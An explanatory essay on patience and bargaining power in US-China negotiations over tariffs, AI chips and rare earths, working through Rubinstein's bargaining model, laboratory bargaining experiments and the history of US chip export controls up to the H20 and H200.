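# Patience and bargaining power in US-China negotiations over chips and AI

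## What the United States and China are negotiating over

The United States and China are the world's two largest economies and the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Since 2025 their governments have been bargaining over tariffs, the advanced computer chips that American companies design, and the rare-earth metals that Chinese companies refine. In 2026 they added the risks of AI to the agenda. Under a truce that has held since autumn 2025, each side has suspended some of its tariffs and export restrictions while the talks go on. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

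The main negotiators are Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, but the two presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, make the larger decisions. The presidents agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In 2026 they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their next meeting is due at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, as the Russian news agency Interfax reported in *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

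### Chips, compute and export licences

An AI chip is a processor built mostly to multiply large grids of numbers. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel, with fast memory close by. A laptop's main processor handles all sorts of tasks, a few at a time. AI chips suit modern AI models because the models consist largely of such grids. The numbers in the grids are the model's parameters. Developers train a model by running text or other data through it and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Running the finished model takes the same sort of arithmetic for every word of output. "Compute" usually means the capacity to do all this, which in practice means AI chips in data centres.

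The number of chips a country has affects how quickly it can train AI models, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one). A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. A chip such as the H200, made by the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would take about 1.7 million days, twenty thousand chips would take about 87 days, and two thousand would take almost two and a half years. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations, but a tenth of the chips would still take ten times as long. A country short of chips can still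 build AI, but it has to take longer, train smaller models or find methods that use less compute, and it has less capacity left for serving users.

Governments control the trade in such goods mainly through export licences. An export licence is official permission to ship a specified product to a specified buyer abroad. Where the law requires one, officials can refuse an application, attach conditions or leave it undecided. A general licence covers a whole class of shipments in advance, so exporters need not apply for each sale. After Busan, the White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, including gallium and graphite (Fortune, 2025). The type of licence matters in a negotiation because a government that licenses each sale separately can restrict supply without announcing it.

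The United States uses licences to control which chips Chinese companies may buy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip they could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies can get around these licences by renting computing power in data centres abroad, but the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that too in November 2026.

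### Rare earths and magnets

The rare earths are seventeen metals: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides. Most are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they seldom occur in rich deposits and are found mixed together. Their most important use is in permanent magnets. An alloy of the rare earth neodymium with iron and boron makes the strongest permanent magnets in wide commercial use, and a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer rare earths, keeps those magnets strong when they get hot. Stronger magnets allow smaller and lighter motors, so carmakers, drone builders and arms manufacturers all want them. Chinese export controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to The Conversation's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026).

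Mining rare earths is easier than refining them. The elements are so chemically similar that a refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of stages of solvent to separate them, and each stage shifts the mixture only slightly. Other plants then turn the purified products into metal, alloy and magnets. It takes years to build a refinery and learn to run it well, and the waste is expensive to handle and sometimes radioactive. A country with a mine but no refinery still depends on whoever does the refining. For years, the Mountain Pass mine in California sent its concentrated ore to China to be refined.

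China is the world's dominant miner and refiner of rare earths, as The News International's *China's control of rare earths takes center stage ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) notes, and its refining is harder to replace than its mining. American requests reflect this. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China undertook at the Beijing summit to address both shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium (a critical mineral, though not a rare earth) and American concerns about its restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment and technology. A shortage of yttrium hurts factories now, but the equipment restrictions may well matter more in the long run because they prolong other countries' dependence on China.

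### What each side wants and what it can withhold

Washington's first demand is a steady supply of these materials. After the September summit, the White House still aimed to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the earlier promises had evidently not settled the matter. The United States also wants China to buy more American goods. The White House's list of the Beijing commitments includes an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028, on top of an earlier promise to buy soybeans. Trump has also wanted Xi to press Iran to accept American terms for ending its war with the United States.

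China can withhold all of these, but some matter more than others. An American farmer who loses a Chinese customer can usually sell the crop elsewhere for less, but a magnet maker who cannot get dysprosium may have to stop production.

China wants lower and more predictable tariffs, and looser restrictions on advanced chips. It also wants a permanent end to American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that it regards as Chinese territory. *Trump and Xi Jinping head into Washington summit* (Madhani, 2026) reports that the baseline US tariff on Chinese goods peaked at 145% in 2025, and that China answered with 125%. After the Beijing summit, Trump also held off on final approval of a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and described such sales as a "very good negotiating chip". The two countries are therefore bargaining over more than trade, and one may make a concession on soybeans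 in return for something in a different field.

The two governments sometimes describe the same meeting differently. The White House announced that China would address the rare-earth shortages, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry's summary of the summit did not mention rare earths (The Express Tribune, *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages*, 2026). The White House list is good evidence of what Washington asked for and believes it obtained, but weaker evidence of what Beijing considers itself bound to do.

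Withholding something gives a government leverage only if the loss hurts the other side more than its own, and both governments are working to make themselves less vulnerable to such losses. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. The US government has put billions of dollars into mining and processing critical minerals at home. Neither country has ended its dependence on the other so far, and chips and export controls were still in dispute after Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

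### Trade deals and safety agreements

Tariffs, soybeans, aircraft and magnets are matters for a trade deal. Both countries gain from trading, and they bargain over how to divide the gains. Each side can check fairly easily whether the other is keeping its word, because the goods either arrive or don't. In September, Bessent said China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). If one side cheats, the other can restore a tariff or stop issuing licences within days. Neither government needs to trust the other very much, because it can withdraw its own concessions about as fast as it discovers a breach.

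An AI safety agreement, in the strong sense, would limit what both countries build. The two governments might, for instance, cap the compute that any developer may use to train a single model. In return, both would face a lower risk of an accident, or of a race that neither controls. Here cheating is much harder to see, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A penalty may also come too late, if the violator has by then gained a lead that tariffs cannot reverse. Such an agreement therefore needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. What the two governments have agreed on AI so far is more modest and does not limit what either country may build: a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, by Bessent's account, the principle that humans should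 take part in military decisions that involve AI.

Chip sales blur the distinction between trade and AI safety negotiations. A government can reverse a tariff cut but cannot recall chips once they have shipped, and those chips will keep working for years even if the deal collapses. Selling chips is therefore a trade concession with a lasting effect on compute, which a later safety agreement would probably have to count and limit.

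### What waiting means

Four concepts help in thinking about who gains when talks drag on, and a rent negotiation illustrates them all. Suppose a tenant's lease has run out, and she and her landlord are negotiating a new two-year lease. While they talk, she stays in the flat and pays the old rent. The *inside option* is what each of them receives while there is no agreement, which here is the flat for her and the old rent for him. The *outside option* is what each could get by ending the talks for good, which is another flat for her and another tenant for him. *Delay* is the time that passes before they sign, not the length of the lease. *Patience* is how little each of them loses, by their own reckoning, if they sign later rather than sooner.

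Suppose the landlord must show his bank a signed lease by the end of the month, while the tenant has no deadline. He will probably accept a lower rent to get her signature. If a stranger then offers him the full rent, the tenant loses most of her advantage, even though his deadline and her patience have not changed. Patience and outside options are separate sources of bargaining power, but they are easy to confuse.

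The truce provides most of the inside option, meaning what each side gets while talks continue. Tariffs stay below their peak and at least some rare earths are still traded, though the two governments have signed nothing permanent. The United States would have a good outside option if it could get magnets without relying on Chinese refineries, and China would have one if its AI industry ran on Chinese chips. Each side's patience depends a good deal on domestic politics. Before the Washington summit, Madhani observed that Trump's party faced difficult midterm elections and could hardly risk more economic disruption, while Xi was managing a struggling economy.

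Both presidents nonetheless seem to think that time favours them. Edgard Kagan, a former State Department official who worked on East Asia under Trump and Joe Biden, told Madhani that Trump expects the United States to grow stronger, keep advancing in AI and find other sources of rare earths, while Xi believes the United States is in steep decline. This is Kagan's reading as an outsider, and neither president put it that way himself. Some American commentators share the optimism Kagan attributes to Trump. Olsen (2026), in *Trump and Xi size each other up*, argued after the summit that delay serves the United States for now. The two presidents cannot both be right about which country will be stronger later, but both can be content to wait as long as the truce limits the harm from waiting.

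For a trade deal, the question is who gains from waiting. For a safety agreement, it also matters whether waiting makes compliance easier for each side to verify. It might, if engineers use the time to develop ways of monitoring chips and data centres. But verification might become harder if both countries have far more compute to account for by then and a secret violation gives an advantage sooner. A government's bargaining position could therefore improve while the agreement it hopes to reach becomes harder to verify.

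## How patience and alternatives decide a bargain

Economists' standard account of how patience affects a bargain comes from Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide something they both want, until one accepts the other's offer. The model leaves out bluffing, walkouts and elections, so it is too simple to describe Washington and Beijing, but it isolates the effect of patience. Later economists added alternatives to a deal and private information, one at a time.

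### Offers, counter-offers and a shrinking pie

Suppose governments A and B can share gains worth 100 if they reach a deal. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the talks end and each takes its share. If B refuses, a round passes and B makes a counter-offer. They keep alternating, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts the other's offer. Neither gets anything before they agree. Neither is bound by its earlier offers, and each knows exactly how patient the other is.

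Time is the only pressure on A and B. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a round later, so a higher number means more patience. If A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.90, a share of 50 that arrives one round late is worth 47.5 to A today and 45 to B.

To find the outcome, we can ask what each side would get by refusing. Call x the amount A keeps when A makes the offer, and y the amount B keeps when B makes it. If B turns A down, it can have y a round later, which is worth 0.90y now. A has no reason to offer more than that, and B has no reason to accept less. So A keeps

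x = 100 − 0.90y.

The same reasoning applies when B makes the offer:

y = 100 − 0.95x.

The solution is x = 69.0 and y = 34.5, rounded. If A proposes first, it gets about 69 and B gets 31. If B proposes first, B keeps 34.5 and A gets 65.5. In general, if d₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and d₂ is the other side's, the first proposer's share of the pie is

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

A gains about 3.5 points here by going first, and much more from its greater patience. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.95, the first proposer would get only 51.3 points.

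In the model, B accepts the first offer. If B waited a round, it would get 34.5, which is worth the same to it as the 31 it can have now. A would get 65.5, which is worth only 62.2 to it now. A can therefore offer B just enough not to wait and keep the value that the delay would have wasted. A can ignore a threat by B to refuse anything below 50, because B would gain nothing by carrying it out. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

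Rubinstein proved that no other outcome passes this test. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which works here as follows. If M is the most that B could keep when B proposes, A never needs to offer B more than 0.90M, so A can count on at least 100 − 0.90M when A proposes. A can secure 0.95 times that amount by refusing B's offer. M therefore cannot exceed 100 − 0.95(100 − 0.90M), and so cannot exceed 34.5. A matching argument shows that B never has to settle for less than 34.5 when B proposes, so 34.5 is the only possible amount.

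Real negotiators can usually answer an offer at once. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears, and A's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are A's and B's discount rates. A's discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.1% a round and B's factor of 0.90 to about 10.5%, so A's share approaches 67%.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters in this formula. A would still get two-thirds if the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, although delay would then barely hurt either side. This is a reason to use the model cautiously. Nobody can estimate a government's discount rate to a tenth of a percentage point, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference would decide who gets two-thirds.

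Delay may also cost a fixed sum per round instead of a fraction of the prize. A tariff that costs an economy a billion dollars a month is closer to this case. Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey that the predictions then become extreme. If each round of delay costs A 1 and B 2, A gets all 100 when it proposes first and 99 when B does. The size of the gap between their costs hardly matters. If A's cost were 1.9, it would still get all 100 when it proposes first, and 98.1 when B does. If the two costs are equal, many outcomes are possible, including some in which the sides refuse offers before they settle. Applying the theory to a trade dispute therefore requires judging how delay hurts each country as well as how much. Delay probably imposes both fixed and proportional costs on the United States and China.

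### What each side has without a deal

So far, A and B have had no income before signing and no alternative to a deal. If they are also equally patient and offers come quickly, each would get 50. Now suppose A has an alternative worth 30 and B still has none. How much the alternative helps A depends on when A can collect the 30.

If A can collect the 30 only by leaving the talks for good, the 30 is an outside option. A still gets 50, because B knows that A would not give up 50 to collect 30. If the outside option were worth 60, A would leave if B offered only 50, so B would have to offer 60 and keep 40. An outside option raises A's share only if it is worth more than A would get anyway, and then only to the value of the option. If the two sides' outside options added up to more than 100, they would not make a deal.

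If A receives the 30 while the talks go on, it is an inside option, equivalent to a steady income that would be worth 30 in total if the talks never ended. The two sides now bargain over the 70 that a deal would add, and A gets its 30 plus half of the 70, or 65. We can see why by returning to separate rounds with both discount factors at 0.95, where the income comes to 1.5 a round. B's offers must match what A would get by refusing, which is 1.5 immediately plus A's discounted share in the next round. A can expect the same extra 1.5 in every later round of disagreement, so its share rises to 65.9 if it proposes first and 64.1 if B does.

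The talks may also collapse even though neither side wants them to. A military incident near Taiwan, for instance, could end the US-China talks overnight. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) separated two reasons for reaching agreement, impatience and the risk of breakdown. If the risk of breakdown is the only reason the sides have to settle, what each would have after a breakdown affects the split in the same way as an inside option.

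| What A has, if B has nothing | A's share of 100 |
|---|---|
| No alternative | 50 |
| An outside option of 30 | 50 |
| An outside option of 60 | 60 |
| An inside option of 30 | 65 |
| 30 after an accidental breakdown, if that risk is the only pressure to settle | 65 |

It is a mistake to treat every alternative as a starting point and split whatever remains. That method would give A 65 for an outside option of 30 and 80 for one of 60. Binmore and colleagues observe in their survey that economists who model wage negotiations commonly make this mistake.

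A shared risk of breakdown also reduces the advantage of patience. If A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, A gets two-thirds. If there is also a 10% annual risk that the talks collapse and leave both with nothing, the effective rates rise to 15% and 20%. A's share drops to about 57%, because most of the pressure to settle now comes from a risk that both sides face equally. Calm relations lower that risk, so they improve a patient government's bargaining position in addition to their usual benefits.

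With equal patience, A's share is 50 plus half the difference between A's inside option and B's. Withholding something therefore gives a side leverage when it lowers the other side's inside option by more than its own. Suppose B can cut off A's income of 30 by refusing to sell it a mineral, and B loses the equivalent of 10 in sales. A's share falls from 65 to 55, so the cutoff improves B's bargain despite the lost sales. If B lost 40 instead, A's share would rise to 70, and B would do better to keep selling.

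The formula also suggests that a truce can give both sides less reason to hurry without strengthening either side's position. If each side receives the equivalent of 30 while the talks continue, they still split the pie evenly, but a deal adds only 40 to what they already have. With a discount factor of 0.95, a round of delay then wastes 2 instead of 5. The Busan truce plausibly reduces the pressure to settle in this way, though nobody has measured by how much.

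These calculations treat the inside options as fixed, but each government decides month by month how many export licences to issue, and so partly controls what the other receives while they talk. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) studied a version of Rubinstein's model in which a game between the players determines their payoffs during disagreement, and showed that it can have several equilibria. A threat to withhold licences may then work partly because both governments expect it to, and the theory no longer predicts a single division of the gains.

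### Why real talks stall

In Rubinstein's model the first offer is accepted, whereas the American and Chinese governments have been talking since 2025. One likely reason is that the model assumes each side knows exactly how patient the other is and what alternatives it has. Governments have to guess at these, and each has a reason to mislead the other.

Anat Admati and Motty Perry showed in 1987 how a bargainer can use delay to convey information that the other side would not believe if simply told. In their model, a seller bargains with a buyer, and only the buyer knows how much it values the goods. The buyer can also choose how long to wait before answering an offer.

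As a simplified example, suppose a buyer values a shipment at either 100 or 60, and the seller does not know which. If the seller knew, it would settle for half that value, either 50 or 30. A buyer who values the shipment at 100 would like to pass for one who values it at 60, but claiming the lower value proves nothing because either buyer could do so. Waiting can be proof because delay reduces the value of a deal. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, waiting seven rounds for a price of 30 would give the buyer with the higher value a gain worth 49 today. Paying 50 at once gives it a gain of 50, so it does not wait. The buyer with the lower value gains 21 by waiting and only 10 by paying 50 at once, so it waits. The seller can infer from the delay that the buyer has the lower value, and it reduces its price. The delay wastes part of the gain from trade, but without it the seller would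 have no reason to believe the buyer.

The same logic could apply to a government with a large stock of magnets or chips. It can let the talks drag on with little harm, while a government that is only pretending to have such a stock would suffer more from the delay. Theory also predicts an advantage for the side that others perceive as more patient (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024, *Patience Is Power*), so both governments have a motive to look relaxed about a deadline whatever they feel. A relaxed manner is therefore weak evidence of patience, and a willingness to bear visible losses is better evidence.

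When one side has private information, an outside option can hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who can break off the talks and sell on the open market. This option limits how far a buyer who places a low value on the goods can use delay to prove it. Buyers who value the goods highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller can end up worse off than if it had no other market.

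In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul offered another explanation for delay, based on reputations for stubbornness. In their model, a bargainer has a small chance of being truly stubborn and never accepting less than a fixed demand. This gives flexible bargainers a reason to act stubborn too. Suppose A and B each demand 60 of the 100, both discount the future by 5% a month, and each sees a 10% chance that the other is truly stubborn. Whoever gives in first gets 40, and the other gets 60.

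A flexible government that holds out for a month loses about 2, because it delays the 40 it could have by giving in. It will hold out only if there is at least roughly a 10% chance that the other side gives in during that month, which would bring it an extra 20. In equilibrium each side gives in at that rate. The chance that both are still holding out is then about 30% after six months and 9% after a year. After 23 months every flexible government has given in, and the talks are still going only if both sides are truly stubborn. A flexible side can expect no more than the 40 it would have got by conceding on the first day. The two could have had 50 each, so together they lose a fifth of the pie by posturing.

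Patience still helps in this contest, because the side that discounts the future more heavily may give in at the start. But each side's beliefs about the other's stubbornness also matter, and a government may refuse a reasonable offer today mainly to protect its reputation for the next round.

Bargaining can be delayed even when neither side has secrets. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to commit to a demand so firmly that the other side has to give way. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) turns this idea into a model in which a player who backs down from a demand faces a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. Both players know everything about each other, yet some equilibria involve delay, with extreme opening demands that soften over time. A president who has promised voters never to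 sell China a certain chip is in roughly this position.

Two more causes of delay are specific to international politics. First, governments must enforce whatever they sign. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that caring about the future makes enforcement easier but can also make states hold out for better terms. Second, a side that expects to grow weaker or stronger may be unable to make a promise the other can rely on. This problem is most serious for the proposed pause on frontier AI.

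### What people do when money is at stake

Economists began testing these predictions in the 1980s by paying volunteers to bargain. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth published one of the best-known tests of discounting in 1989. *Bargaining experiments*, a set of lecture slides by Falk, describes the test's two-round games, in which pairs of volunteers divided $30. Each person played ten games against different opponents, always in the same role, and was paid for one game chosen at random. If the responder refused the opening offer, the money shrank to 0.4 or 0.6 of its value, with a separate factor for each player, and the responder then made a counter-offer. If the proposer refused the counter-offer, both got nothing.

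In theory, the responder can demand almost everything in the final round, because the proposer gets nothing by refusing. The proposer should therefore open by offering $12 or $18, which is $30 times the responder's discount factor. The proposer's discount factor should not affect the offer.

When both factors were 0.4, offers converged on the predicted $12. But when Ochs and Roth raised only the proposer's factor to 0.6, which should have changed nothing, offers became statistically indistinguishable from an even split of $15. Responders rejected 16% of opening offers across the experiment's 760 bargains. In 81% of those cases, they then made a counter-offer that would have left them with less money than they had just refused, giving up money to avoid a split they disliked. For example, a responder with a factor of 0.4 who rejects $12 and then asks for $25 of the original $30 would take home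 only $10.

Instructions and experience seem to affect such behaviour. In an earlier experiment described on the same slides, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had players bargain over 100 pence in a two-round game. The most common opening offer was 50 pence in the first game. When the responders from that game made the offers in a second game, it fell to the predicted 25 pence. But the written instructions had told players that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from learning and how much from a wish to help the experimenters.

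Games without a fixed last round are closer to Rubinstein's model. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak compare two Israeli studies from 1990 that used similar designs and got opposite results. In one, Weg and colleagues had volunteers divide 60 shekels under three conditions. The discount factors for the first and second mover were 0.90 and 0.50 in the first condition, 0.67 each in the second, and 0.50 and 0.90 in the third. Rubinstein's model predicts that the first mover would get 91%, 60% and 18% respectively, but the average final offers were in the reverse order. The players seem to have aimed for equal amounts of money in hand by giving a larger share to the one whose money was shrinking faster.

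In the other study, Rapoport and colleagues had volunteers bargain over how to divide 30 shekels and charged each player a fixed sum for every round. One player might pay 0.1 shekels a round and the other 2.5. In theory, the player who pays less should get nearly everything, and that is broadly what happened as players gained experience.

Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to what the weaker player can achieve by refusing offers. When the money shrinks by a fraction each round, as in the first study, a weak player who keeps refusing pushes both payoffs towards zero, so both players end up with equally little. When each round costs a fixed sum, as in the second, every refusal leaves the weak player further behind. A later experiment by Zwick and Chen fits this account: high-cost players made fewer self-defeating counter-offers as their own cost of refusing rose, and more as the other side's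 cost rose.

More recent evidence gives the theory of patience more support, at least on the direction of the effect. Kim and colleagues had 348 students bargain over $50. The talks took minutes, but each refusal delayed the eventual payment by a week for some players and a month for others, and both players in a pair knew each other's delay. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game. The players with the shorter delay did better, which is good evidence that patience gives some bargaining power. However, the average effect was under 3.5% of the $50, and about half of all opening proposals were even splits. When the experimenters postponed every payment by a further week, so that nobody could be paid on the day of the session, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

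The effect is small, but the theory would not predict a very large one in this design. If students discounted money by 1% a week, for instance, the risk of termination would give them effective discount factors of about 0.74 and 0.72. Under Rubinstein's formula, the patient player would then get 60% when proposing first, and the impatient player would get 55% when proposing first. The 25% risk of termination hurts both players equally and far outweighs the difference in their patience, as the shared risk of breakdown did in the example of A and B.

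Experiments on outside options have had mixed results. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had pairs bargain over £7 that shrank by 10% after each refusal. One player could leave the talks and take nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version. Splitting the difference would give that player £4.50 with the £2 option and £5.50 with the £4 option. The strategic theory, in which an outside option matters only if someone would use it, predicts about £3.30 when the option is nothing or £2, and £4 when it is £4. The results supported the strategic theory, as agreements stayed near an even split when the option was small and moved towards £4 when it was large. But the test was fairly gentle, because neither prediction required anyone to accept much less than half.

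The theory did worse in harsher tests. In a 1994 experiment that Zwick and Mak also describe, Weg and Zwick had volunteers divide $20 when one player paid $2 a round and the other paid 10 cents. In half the games, either player could quit, receiving none of the money and still owing the costs of past rounds. In theory, such a worthless option should not affect the outcome. But when low-cost players moved first for the third time, they got at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without a quit option and in none of the games with one. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the possibility that an insulted opponent might leave was apparently enough to restrain the stronger player.

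Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first in a single experiment. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and players often wasted money. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have. But behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a bigger difference. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion, that learning, rationality and fairness all help determine the outcome.

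### From volunteers to governments

Rubinstein does not think his model should predict behaviour. Zwick and Mak report that he compares economic models to fables, which leave out distracting detail to make a point. The experiments suggest that he is too modest about some parts of the theory, but they do rule out calculating a country's share of the gains from a formula. If we learned that Beijing discounts the future half as heavily as Washington, we could reasonably expect Beijing to get somewhat better terms, but not the two-thirds share that the formula gives.

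Governments should make fewer plain mistakes than students, because they have staff who can work out what they would lose by refusing an offer, and they bargain with the same opponent for decades. But their leaders answer to a public or a party that may punish an unequal deal more severely than a damaging delay. A president may therefore serve his own interest by turning down a useful but humiliating offer, even if his country loses by it. Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, found that unequal power led to more of the repeated refusals that cause damaging delays, and that getting players to take the other's perspective did not reduce them. If governments behave at all similarly, the side with more leverage may get less by using all of it than by holding some back.

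An even split may attract governments less strongly than it attracts bargainers in the laboratory. Fifteen dollars each is obviously equal, but there is no agreed rate of exchange between dysprosium licences, soybeans and H200 chips. The two governments can sincerely disagree about which package is fair, and both can feel cheated by the same one. They may resort to trading like for like, such as a tariff cut for a tariff cut, because both can see that it is equal.

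The Israeli studies also give a reason to check, in each dispute between the two countries, whether holding out makes the sides more or less equal. If a halt in magnet supplies hurts both economies about equally, the weaker party can hold out and may well get better terms than its weakness would suggest. Holding out is much harder if every month without a deal leaves that party further behind.

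## US chip export controls and the offers to sell weaker chips

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, under President Joe Biden, to slow China's development of advanced AI. The controls reduce what bargaining theory calls China's inside option, because China has less compute until the two sides agree. They also reduce American chipmakers' sales. How much leverage the controls give Washington depends on how quickly China's loss grows and how soon Chinese companies can make good chips. Since 2025 the Trump administration has offered to sell China some weaker chips, and Beijing has refused most of them.

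### The rules from 2022 to January 2025

The US Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the controls began, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the first limit.

| Rule | What it restricted | Main threshold |
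|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips | A score of 4,800 and a link to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | AI chips | A score of 4,800 at any link speed, or as little as 1,600 for chips with a high score per square millimetre |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, and 140 more companies | Memory faster than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
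| January 2025 | AI chips sold to most of the world | A three-year national limit of 790 million points, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

Nvidia redesigned its products twice to stay within the limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia cut the A100's data-exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its arithmetic speed and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition. It also began to limit arithmetic performance per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many small chips.

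Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of that density. The H20 can do only about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200, but its memory is 83% as fast. A chip running a finished model must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory as it produces text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them.

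The 2024 rule was aimed more at Chinese manufacturers than at Chinese buyers. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and without it a company will struggle to build a competitive AI chip. The Trump administration withdrew the January 2025 worldwide limits in May 2025, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes. A separate January rule required contract manufacturers such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, to treat an advanced chip as restricted unless an approved company vouched that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

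### Why the cost to China builds slowly

Export controls stop a country from adding the best chips but let it keep the chips it already has. Chinese companies also bought large numbers of chips before new rules took effect. The loss is therefore small at first and grows as the old chips meet a smaller share of a modern AI industry's needs.

A simple model shows how a fixed limit on chip speed can widen a gap in compute over time. Suppose countries A and B each start with 2 units of compute and buy a million chips a year. When the controls begin, a million of the newest chips add 1 unit. A can always buy the newest chips, which double in speed every two years, while B can buy only chips as fast as the original ones. After one year, A has 3.4 units and B has 3. After five years, A has 17.9 and B has 7.

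The last column of the table adds a chip industry in B that supplies a tenth of a unit in the first year and doubles its output every year.

| Years under controls | B's compute as a share of A's, imports only | With home-made chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 61% | 69% |
| 5 | 39% | 56% |
| 7 | 24% | 58% |

In the first year B loses an eighth of its relative position, which is hardly enough to make a government give way on Taiwan or rare earths. The larger losses come later, and B's leaders may discount them. With a discount factor of 0.90 a year, a loss five years away counts 59% as much as the same loss today. A government that imposes such controls to gain leverage has to be patient, because its bargaining position is weakest at the start.

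If B makes its own chips, its relative position stops falling in the sixth year and then recovers, because its output doubles every year while A's purchases grow by about 40% a year. If B's output also grew by 40% a year, B would be down to 31% after seven years and still falling. People who disagree about whether time favours the controls mostly disagree about how fast B's output will grow.

US export controls have probably helped Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, develop its AI chips. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to buy those chips because Nvidia sold better ones, with software their engineers already knew. A chipmaker needs customers to fund its next design and to find the faults in its software. The US gave Huawei more of them by blocking sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, which left Chinese companies without a better alternative.

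### From the H20 to the H200

Offering weaker chips is partly an attempt to win those customers back. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, November 2025) said the administration wanted the world's AI to run on American hardware, even when the users were Chinese companies, and believed this would preserve American leverage. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) similarly argued that limited sales tie Chinese companies to American hardware and software and delay an independent Chinese alternative. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said more bluntly on television in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to refuse the chips.

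Selling weaker chips to China works only if the chips are attractive compared with Huawei's but still too weak to let China catch up with the United States. The range of chips that meet both requirements narrows whenever Huawei improves, so Washington has to keep offering stronger chips to find buyers. Each offer is also hard to reverse once the chips have shipped.

The H20 came first. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell it to China, which halted sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. According to The Cairo Review, American officials saw the H20 as the last hardware choke point, because reasoning systems and agents depend heavily on running models. In July the administration decided to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

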